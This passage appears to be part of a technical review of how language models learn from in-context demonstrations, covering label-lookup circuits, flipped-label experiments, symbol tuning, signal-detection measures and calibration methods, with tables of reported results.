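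They had also expected that if the model needed many readers only because each one is weak, a few strengthened readers could replace the others. They disabled seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, but this recovered only part of the loss. The other readers must supply information that those three lack.

Gao and Gao limit their claims to short sentences, two classes and at most twelve demonstrations. The circuit also doesn't account for the part of an answer that comes from a label's ordinary meaning.

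### Other routes from the demonstrations to the answer

Cho, Kato and colleagues had earlier found a similar sequence of steps in models of up to 70 billion parameters on six real datasets (*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, 2024). In their account, the model encodes each text, merges it into the label token, and retrieves labels whose stored text resembles the query.

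Their ablations suggest that this is only part of the mechanism. Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 68.6% with four demonstrations. Blocking attention from the label tokens to the final position in every layer lowered this by about 10 percentage points, while blocking random connections had almost no effect. Removing the demonstrations lowered it by about 18 points, so some of their benefit must come through other routes. For example, the colon before each label already holds the model's prediction for that demonstration, and the final position can attend to it directly.

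Demonstrations can also affect one another. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that gathering information from the label tokens explained only part of Gemma-2 2B's performance. The model's representations of later demonstrations also included information from earlier ones, especially the one just before. A lookup over independent entries would not need these connections, whereas a second gradient step would need some exchange between demonstrations. However, the finding does not show that the connections carry errors for such a step to correct.

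### Does attaching a label count as adapting a classifier?

A lookup by class works only if the model already represents the class. Gao and Gao tried demonstrations that sorted words by parity or by their third letter, and others that followed rules about digits. The models never learned these rules, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A linear classifier also could not recover any of these classes from the internal state at the final arrow.

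When the researchers wrote a class into the label tokens and the final arrow by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The intervention supplied the classes of both the demonstrations and the query, so it shows that the lookup can use a class it is given, but not that a model could work out the class itself. The demonstrations in these experiments attached labels to distinctions the model could already make.

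Even so, the result can behave like a change of classifier weights. Wang and colleagues give the algebra. Suppose the prompt has one "foo" and one "bar". The softmax total cancels, as it does in the margin, so the logarithm of the ratio of their attention shares is

log(a_foo / a_bar) = q·(k_foo − k_bar) / √d

Here q is the attention query vector, which describes the item to classify, and k_foo and k_bar are the keys at the two labels. If the model's margin follows these attention shares, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the difference between the keys.

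For example, suppose q and the keys contain only favourability and food content, and ignore the factor √d. A pleasant meal at (1, 1) labelled "foo" and a bad meal at (−1, 1) labelled "bar" give the weights (2, 0), so the classifier uses only favourability. If the "bar" example is instead a pleasant train journey at (1, −1), the weights are (0, 2), and the classifier uses only food content. The boundary turns by 90 degrees without any change to the model's parameters.

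So a lookup can adapt a classifier in the behavioural sense if the features already exist. Logistic regression on fixed features has the same restriction, and few people would deny that it fits a classifier. But the algebra does not show that a language model stores both features in its keys. Gao and Gao describe the stored class as a single direction for each task. A single direction is enough for two classes, but their description does not settle what determines it when the demonstrations are consistent with more than one distinction.

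The features may not be entirely fixed. Cho and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of sentences became more similar to those of a separate sentence encoder as the prompt included more demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore make a distinction clearer in the model's representations, as well as attach labels to it.

Cho and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, which assigns each text to the class with the nearest average state. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own answers. The comparison favours the classifier, because it learned from 256 labelled texts while the prompts had only four demonstrations. Still, the result shows that the model's internal state contained information about the classes that its answers did not reflect.

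### Comparison with nearest neighbours

If language models look up labels by similarity, their answers should resemble those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with nearest neighbours and logistic regression on six datasets. For each test item, all five methods used the same examples. The table gives accuracy with ten examples. The last two columns give GPT-4o-mini's agreement with each classifier, measured by Cohen's kappa on a sample of 50 items per dataset. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

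| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen | Kappa, neighbours | Kappa, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 88% | 88% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category (topic) | 82% | 83% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 59% | 58% | 58% | 54% | 52% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 78% | 78% | 78% | 71% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
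| SST-2 (sentiment) | 72% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 93% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 46% | 56% | 70% | 62% | 59% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Similar accuracy does not mean similar answers. On AuTexTification, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours were about equally accurate but agreed hardly more often than chance.

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to logistic regression, but the difference is small. With ten examples, the average kappa over the six datasets was 0.49 for nearest neighbours and 0.48 for logistic regression with GPT-4o-mini, 0.69 and 0.65 with Llama, and 0.37 and 0.35 with Qwen. With 50 items per dataset, these differences are weak evidence for either mechanism.

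Agreement tended to be higher when the examples were more relevant to the test item. With ten examples, agreement between GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of relevance. This correlation is based on only six datasets, which also differ in other ways. Implicit Prompts had the second-highest relevance rating but a kappa of only 0.39.

The choice of examples makes the comparison harder to interpret. Narnoli and Surdeanu used a sentence encoder to select the training examples most similar to each test item. Their main nearest-neighbour classifier gave each of these examples one vote, so it returned the most common label in the prompt. A language model that also returned the most common label would always match it, without comparing the query to any demonstration.

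On AG News, all ten examples had the same label for 49% of test items. GPT-4o-mini matched the vote on 99.4% of those items and on 82% of the others. Weighting the votes by similarity gave nearly the same accuracy, so it did little to separate similarity from label frequency. Randomly chosen demonstrations would be a better test, because the classifier would have to find the relevant ones itself.

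Logistic regression was also a weak representative of gradient-based learning. Its features were word frequencies computed from a handful of texts, whereas the nearest-neighbour method benefited from the sentence encoder. Logistic regression was the only gradient-trained method compared, and Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear method, such as a neural network, might match the language models better.

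Neither classifier could use the meanings of the labels. On SST-2, whose labels are "positive" and "negative", all three language models beat both classifiers by at least 17 percentage points. With only one example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen scored 92% and 94%, so most of their accuracy on this dataset probably came from pretraining rather than looking up labels in the prompt.

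## Can examples reverse the meaning of a label?

A language model can label most SST-2 reviews correctly just from what "positive" and "negative" mean. Flipping the labels in the examples makes them contradict this knowledge. A learner with no prior would adopt the flipped rule as readily as the ordinary one, while a model that only refines what it learned in pretraining would go on calling good reviews "positive".

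Other ways of changing the labels are weaker tests of whether examples can reverse a label's meaning. The last two columns of the table give the expected answer for a new good review.

| Labels in the prompt | Good reviews | Bad reviews | Learner without a prior | Model using only label meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | either | either | no basis for a choice | positive |
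| Invented | foo | bar | foo | no basis for a choice |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| All identical | negative | negative | negative | positive |

The two also disagree when all labels are identical, but a model can then answer "negative" by repeating the only label in the prompt, without connecting labels to reviews. With more than two classes, flipping means exchanging labels by a fixed rule, such as calling every sports article "business".

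Flipped demonstrations can have a large effect without reversing the labels. Suppose a pretrained model classifies reviews by favourability, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of zero. If the demonstrations subtract 0.5 from the weight, every margin halves but every decision stays the same. If they subtract 1, the weight is zero and the model can no longer tell good reviews from bad ones. Subtracting more than 1 reverses the labels. Accuracy near 50% therefore suggests that the demonstrations have cancelled the model's original rule rather than reversed it.

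### Model size and further training

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in tests of five model families. They gave each model 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed flipped demonstrations would score below 50%.

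With every label flipped, the accuracy of the GPT-3 models (350 million to 175 billion parameters) fell no further than about chance, so the demonstrations at most cancelled the models' prior. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Switching every answer would have brought it to 9.7%, so the model went about 84% of the way to a full reversal. Accuracy for Google's PaLM models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) fell as low as 31%. Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override label meanings emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same trend in other model families.

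Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance accuracy when the examples' labels were reversed. Yet it learned invented labels better than PaLM did, by 9.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters. A model can therefore get better at learning a mapping from examples while becoming less likely to apply one that contradicts the labels' usual meanings.

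In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to counteract this by fine-tuning Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letter combinations or unrelated words, so the model had to work out the task from the demonstrations.

Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, but it raised accuracy on new flipped-label tasks by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. Wei, Hou and colleagues also flipped the answers used for scoring, so higher accuracy means the model followed the demonstrations more often. The tuned models reversed the labels on some datasets, but their average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing, so on average the tuning cancelled the labels' usual meaning without reversing it. It also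 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels. How strongly a model relies on the usual meaning of labels thus depends on its training as well as its size.

*Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) applies a similar idea to written definitions of labels. Models trained with ordinary label names scored about the same on new tasks as models trained with symbols, until the researchers swapped the definitions among the names. The paper concludes that training with symbols makes a model rely more on the definitions and less on the names.

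### A measure that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition. The paper concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override label meanings in models of this size.

However, the override rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. If the true label is POS, the flipped label is NEG, and no answer can be both. Even a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would have an override rate of zero, so the result contains no information about the models.

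The informative measure is how often the models gave the flipped label. With two labels, this is 100% minus the reported accuracy. The table shows these figures for SST-2.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
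| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

With eight demonstrations, the base Llama model gave the flipped label more often than the true one, while the instruction-tuned version gave the two about equally often. All eight models shifted further towards the flipped labels when the number of demonstrations rose from four to eight, so the experiment did not find the limit of this shift.

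On AG News, Krishna Kumar rotated the four topic labels in the demonstrations, so that each topic carried another topic's label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the rotated label for 20.8% of articles, less than the 25% expected from guessing. It gave the true label for 43.9%, down from 76.0% without demonstrations, and one of the other two labels for the remaining 35.3%. The demonstrations made the model use its usual labels less often but did not teach it the rotated ones. This supports the claim that these models did not learn a coherent reversal from eight demonstrations.

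The prompts also kept the ordinary instruction, such as "classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG", so a model had to go against both the instruction and the meaning of the labels to follow the flipped demonstrations.

Even smaller models respond to flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave 4 to 32 demonstrations to seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. All seven scored higher against flipped answers with demonstrations than without. But a model that labels 80% of two-class items correctly under the original labels scores only 20% against flipped answers, so it could gain 30 points by guessing at random. The gains show that the demonstrations weakened the prior in these models, but not that they reversed it.

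Reversing an answer may be harder when the model must first work it out by reasoning. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a reasoning task. Gemma-2 models did very poorly when given only demonstrations and much better after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models improved further when they were told explicitly in the prompt that all answers were flipped.

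### Splitting the margin in two

Counting decisions can't show how strongly the two sources of information compete. Gao and Gao measured this with pairs of prompts that had twelve demonstrations each and differed only in their labels. One prompt might label sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", and the other would exchange the two words. In both prompts, a positive margin means that the model favours the label that the demonstrations support. Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meaning of the words:

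margin with ordinary labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R ≈ 2.87 and P ≈ 2.52. Across the three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, R was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P about 2.2 to 2.7. R and P add up to a confident answer with ordinary labels, but nearly cancel when the labels are exchanged.

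Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on Qwen3 base models of four sizes. All figures are in nats.

| Model size | Ordinary labels | Exchanged labels | R, demonstrations | P, word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Word meanings had a stronger effect in larger models, but the effect of the demonstrations grew faster with size. At 8 billion parameters, the average margin with exchanged labels corresponds to odds of nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the demonstrated label. This matches the size trend found in 2023, although all of these models would have counted as small then. The margins are averages over prompts, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the two labels were about equally likely on every prompt.

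The split into P and R is arithmetic and can be calculated for any pair of margins. P is not strictly the prior, because both prompts contain demonstrations. If ordinary labels help the model use the demonstrations, that benefit counts towards P. R is not the effect that the same demonstrations would have with invented labels. In Qwen3-4B, the margin with invented labels was only about 1.6 nats. Gao and Gao found that more attention heads help to copy a label when it is a familiar word, so experiments with "foo" and "bar" can understate how much demonstrations affect ordinary labels.

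The interventions suggest that the two parts depend on partly different components. Removing most of the MLPs in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with ordinary labels but only 1.1 with invented ones. The effect of word meaning therefore seems to depend heavily on computation outside the attention heads that look up labels.

Instruction tuning made both R and P about 2.5 times larger. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75, so the demonstrations outweighed word meanings by 0.55 nats when the labels were flipped. Unlike Flan-PaLM, this model did not become clearly worse at following flipped labels, even though word meanings had a stronger effect on it.

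### Adding more demonstrations

If R keeps growing with the number of demonstrations while P stays fixed, enough demonstrations should reverse the meaning of any label. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested flipped sentiment labels with very long prompts. In later work, Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) cites it as showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of demonstrations.

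In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences from financial news and permuting the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model came to use the permuted labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona, such as a narcissist's, from sample answers to yes-or-no questions.

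They describe the change with a Bayesian formula in which N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour:

log odds of the new rule = log prior odds + γN^(1−α)

If α were zero, every demonstration would add the same amount of evidence, as in exact Bayesian updating on independent demonstrations. When α is positive, later demonstrations add less. For example, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a rule that starts with log odds of −4 (about 55 to 1 against) reaches even odds after 16 demonstrations, and one that starts at −8 (about 3,000 to 1 against) needs 64. Doubling the initial log odds against a rule therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, whereas it would only double the number if α were zero.

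After the formula was fitted to the flipped-label task, its predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour. The data included runs in which Bigelow and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal state to push the model towards or away from the flipped labels. In the formula, adding the vector changes the log odds by a fixed amount, much as changing the prior would.

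Like R − P, the formula combines an existing preference with growing evidence against it from the demonstrations. Its success supports the idea that the two add on a logarithmic scale. That success is weaker evidence that the model selects a known task, because the formula would fit equally well if the model used a lookup whose contribution to the margin grew in the same way.

When α is below 1, the formula has no ceiling, so it implies that enough demonstrations can overcome any prior preference. The fit does not show that this holds for every prior. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned flipped labels only partly and more slowly than arbitrary ones, and then stopped improving. Their prompts had already reached the maximum input length, so they could not test whether more demonstrations would have helped.

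### Frontier models

No one appears to have tested the frontier models of 2026 on flipped labels in the strict sense. The closest test is in *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 3,500 questions about false theories. In one example, the user proposes that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time and gives three worked answers. The user then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, and the correct answer is 8.

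OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answer that fitted the false rule on 40.4% of questions and the correct answer on 49.6%. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 81.9% and 12.9%. Four other models gave the answer that fitted the false rule on 50% to 57% of questions.

The prompts both state the false theory and demonstrate it, but the demonstrations had more effect on Qwen3 base models. Among answers that matched either rule, removing the demonstrations raised the share of correct ones by an average of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for removing the statement. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison for the frontier models. A false formula also doesn't change what an answer means, since "24 newtons" still means 24 newtons. The benchmark therefore shows that a prompt can override facts that strong models very probably know, but it does not show that a prompt can make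 "positive" mean negative.

Li and colleagues also found that symbol tuning can make a model more likely to follow false rules. By the same measure, it lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 24.1% to 8.3% in Qwen3-14B, but made little difference in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training that helps a model disregard a label's usual meaning can also lead it to disregard relevant knowledge about the question.

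### When all the labels agree

Liu studied prompts in which every demonstration has the same label. In the main task, a model reads short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". With eight demonstrations labelled "cat", six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified at most 12% of dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they classified 51% to 86% of them correctly. The models still labelled cat descriptions "cat", so the demonstrations did not reverse the labels. Moving the threshold of a linear classifier would be enough to produce this result.

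Qwen3-8B still labelled 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight labels in the prompt were "cat" and one was "dog", but it got none right when all eight were "cat". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers, and argues that this is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account.

A Bayesian model can still explain a sudden drop. Suppose one of its candidate tasks is to answer "cat" whatever the description, with a 1% chance of answering "dog" instead. A single "dog" label is strong evidence against this task. If an alternative task produces the two labels equally often, replacing that "dog" with an eighth "cat" removes the only exception and multiplies the odds in favour of the constant task by 99.

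The effect of position is harder to explain. One "dog" demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. Exact Bayesian updating on independent demonstrations would not depend on their order. A model that repeated the most recent label would also produce this result, since Liu scored only descriptions of dogs.

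Liu's main argument against the Bayesian account uses invented labels. Each demonstration received "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb" at random. Four models then gave these five words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu reasons that random nonsense fits no known concept, so a Bayesian model should return to sensible answers. But a Bayesian model could learn from the same prompt that answers come from a small set of odd words, even if the labels have no link to the descriptions and it can't tell which word comes next.

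The low probability of "dog" also doesn't show that the invented labels suppressed the word, or that the model had lost the ability to tell dogs from cats. In a related task with four animals, three models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% even without demonstrations. They still picked the right animal 80% to 95% of the time when Liu compared only the four candidate words.

The four-animal task is also evidence against the idea that demonstrations limit the model to a strict list of answers. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels, Qwen3-8B gave "dog" a probability of 41% for descriptions of dogs. This was half the probability when "dog" was among the labels, but far more than the 0.1% without demonstrations. The model seems to have generalized from the three labels to names of animals, including one the prompt never used as a label. The smaller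 Pythia-1B gave "dog" only 3.5%, which is closer to Liu's description.

Liu's last objection is that no Bayesian model would work out the right answer and then discard it. When Liu decoded the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, even with eight identical labels, but later layers switched to the demonstrated label. However, a Bayesian average has to compute each candidate task's prediction before weighting it. A network could therefore compute the ordinary answer first and give it little weight later, once it has taken the labels into account.

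## Do examples change feature weights or only the threshold?

When every demonstration has the label "cat", models label dogs as cats. A new threshold could explain this, but demonstrations might also change how much each feature of an item counts. Both changes can cause the same number of errors, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy alone.

### Matched pairs

Suppose that a model labels reviews "positive" or "negative" and responds to two features. Sentiment, s, is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Length, l, is +1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. Without demonstrations, the margin of "positive" over "negative" is

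margin = 2s + 0.5l

The table shows the margins of four reviews under this rule and after three changes that demonstrations might make.

| Review | 2s + 0.5l | Add 1 | Add 3 | Weights (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, long | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Favourable, short | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Unfavourable, long | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable, short | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
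| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Pair difference for s | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pair difference for l | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows come from matched pairs, items that differ in only one feature. The difference for s is the margin of a favourable review minus the margin of an unfavourable review of the same length. A threshold shift adds the same constant to both margins, which cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't change any pair difference. Changing the weights to (1, 1.5) makes the differences 2 and 3.

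Adding 3 makes the model call every review positive, and changing the weights makes it classify reviews by length. Accuracy is 50% in both cases. Adding 1 moves the threshold but doesn't change accuracy.

Doubling both weights would double the differences, to 8 and 2, but would not change the boundary's angle, so the boundary has turned only if the ratio between the differences changes.

The test is harder with real text because lengthening a review usually adds content too. An experimenter would need many pairs so that accidental differences average out. The margin may also not be linear, so length could matter more for favourable reviews than for unfavourable ones.

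### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how readily the observer gives one of the answers (criterion). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA), c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

In the review example, the hit rate H is the share of favourable reviews the model labels "positive", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of unfavourable reviews it labels "positive". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With H = 84% and FA = 16%, sensitivity d′ is about 2 and the criterion c is 0. If the model shifts toward answering "positive" and the rates rise to 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −1. Accuracy on balanced data drops from 84% to 74%, even though the model separates favourable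 from unfavourable reviews as well as before.

A threshold shift therefore changes c, while a change of weights usually changes d′. But d′ alone does not show which feature's weight changed. It is the distance between the average margins of the two classes divided by the spread within each class, which under 2s + 0.5l is 4/0.5 = 8. Either doubling the weight of length or halving the weight of sentiment would reduce d′ to 4, but the pair differences would be 4 for sentiment and 2 for length in the first case, and 2 and 1 in the second.

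Stating a base rate in the prompt mostly shifts the model's criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI after being told that either 20% or 80% of them were. The higher rate moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either rate, so a shift could not be detected. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons without such one-sided answers, the criterion moved reliably every time and sensitivity only three times. However, these prompts only stated a rate, and demonstrations might convey more than that.

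The formulas assume that margins have the same spread in both classes. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, treating correct and incorrect answers as the two classes, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold alone changes the d′ that the formula gives, so a small change in d′ is weak evidence that the weights have changed. Cacioli also found that temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the output probabilities, changed sensitivity as well as the criterion.

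### Preferences for particular labels

Much of the evidence for threshold shifts comes from errors that favour one label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3's predictions are biased towards labels that are frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words that are common in the model's training text (common-token bias).

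Majority-label bias can make a single demonstration harmful. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model often repeating that demonstration's label. The most recent label could also outweigh the most frequent one. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the same model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set "negative". The brake heads that Gao and Gao found in newer models work against this preference. GPT-3 showed common-token bias even without demonstrations, predicting the DBPedia class "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

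These preferences usually shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability for many negative reviews. Raising the threshold for "positive" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.68, or from a margin of 0 to about 0.75 nats, brought accuracy to 94%. The model already ranked most negative reviews below most positive ones, so the main problem was the threshold.

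Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias directly in ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. One of their measures compares each label's average probability p̄(y) with an equal share among K labels:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/K|

For two labels with average probabilities of 75% and 25%, this measure is 0.25. The other measure, RSD, is the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies divided by overall accuracy. On balanced data with two classes, a model that always gives the same label has an RSD of 1. Base models had an RSD of around 0.9 with at most two demonstrations and around 0.4 with eight. So adding demonstrations usually reduced label bias.

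Reif and Schwartz also varied the balance of labels in prompts with eight demonstrations, on 197 two-label tasks. On average, bias hardly rose until seven or all eight demonstrations had the same label. This may still be consistent with majority-label bias, because both measures ignore which label a model prefers. If a model already favours "yes", a majority of "yes" labels should increase its bias and a majority of "no" labels should reduce it. Reif and Schwartz averaged over prompts with either majority, so opposite threshold shifts could have cancelled out.

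### What a constant can correct

Zhao and colleagues corrected label preferences with a method they call contextual calibration. It resembles zeroing a scale before use. They kept the demonstrations and replaced the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". To correct the prediction for a real item x, the method divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the highest result. For two labels, taking logarithms turns this into

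corrected margin(x) = margin(x) − margin("N/A")

Here the method subtracts about 0.48 nats from every margin. The corrected threshold may be better or worse than the original, but no pair difference changes.

Content-free text can itself favour a label. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and "N/A" replaces both, a model may favour "yes" because the two match. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, avoid this by subtracting each label's average log-probability over a batch of real, unlabelled test items:

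corrected margin(x) = margin(x) − average margin in the batch

About ten items were enough for strong results. The correction centres the margins on zero, which suits test sets where both labels are about equally common. If 90% of the items were positive, the correction could cause many of them to be classified as negative.

Contextual calibration changes only the threshold for the margin, not the feature weights, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a rotation of the decision boundary and batch calibration as a shift. The rotation takes place in a plot whose axes are the probabilities of the two labels, p₀ and p₁, where the corrected boundary is the line p₀ = αp₁. In logarithms, this is log p₀ − log p₁ = log α, where the left side is the margin and log α is the new threshold.

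Since such methods only add constants, they can shift a decision boundary but can't change its direction. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) gives an example of a systematically wrong model whose accuracy is 50% even with the best threshold. The paper's own method learns a correction from labelled data. This correction can also reverse the boundary, and it raises accuracy to 80% in the same example. But reversing the sign of every margin would not help a model that relies on length instead of sentiment, because the ratio of the two weights would stay the same.

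Calibration can also show whether adding demonstrations does more than move the threshold. The table gives the accuracy Zhao and colleagues reported for GPT-3 on SST-2 before and after contextual calibration.

| Demonstrations | 2.7B | 2.7B, calibrated | 175B | 175B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 67.3% | 79.1% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
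| 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The smaller model seems to perform worse with eight demonstrations than with one. After calibration, it performs slightly better with eight, which suggests that the extra demonstrations moved its threshold to a poor position while its ability to separate the reviews stayed the same or improved.

In the larger model, a single demonstration raised calibrated accuracy from 75.8% to 94.7%. If calibration found a good threshold in both cases, the demonstration must have changed more than the threshold. The evidence that calibration did so is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues showed that contextual calibration came close to the best possible correction of its kind on AG News but did not test this on SST-2. The table also can't show which features gained weight, and the model may only have learned what sort of answer to give.

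Zhou and colleagues' results show that many errors can remain after batch calibration. With one demonstration per class, calibration raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smallest of the three Google PaLM 2 models they tested, from 66.2% to 74.4% on 13 tasks. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, still not far above chance.

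They also tried multiplying the correction by a factor learned from labelled data. With two labels, varying this factor can produce any threshold, unless the average margin is zero. On WiC, PaLM 2-S scored about 63% with the demonstrations they used, whether or not the correction included the learned factor. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from something other than the threshold, such as wrong feature weights or the lack of a feature that represents word meaning well enough.

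Calibration sometimes made results worse. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration increased label bias in instruction-tuned models, perhaps because "N/A" is unlike the inputs those models saw in training. They had more success when they removed one demonstration at a time, used it as the query and averaged the resulting probabilities. This method also applies a constant correction to each label, but it estimates the constants from realistic inputs.

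### Changes hidden by a strong label preference

A threshold far from the middle can hide other effects of the prompt. In the review example, suppose some demonstrations have already added 3 to every margin, so the model calls all four reviews positive. If further demonstrations then change the weights from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1.5), the margins become 5.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The model still calls every review positive, so its decisions alone don't show that the weights changed.

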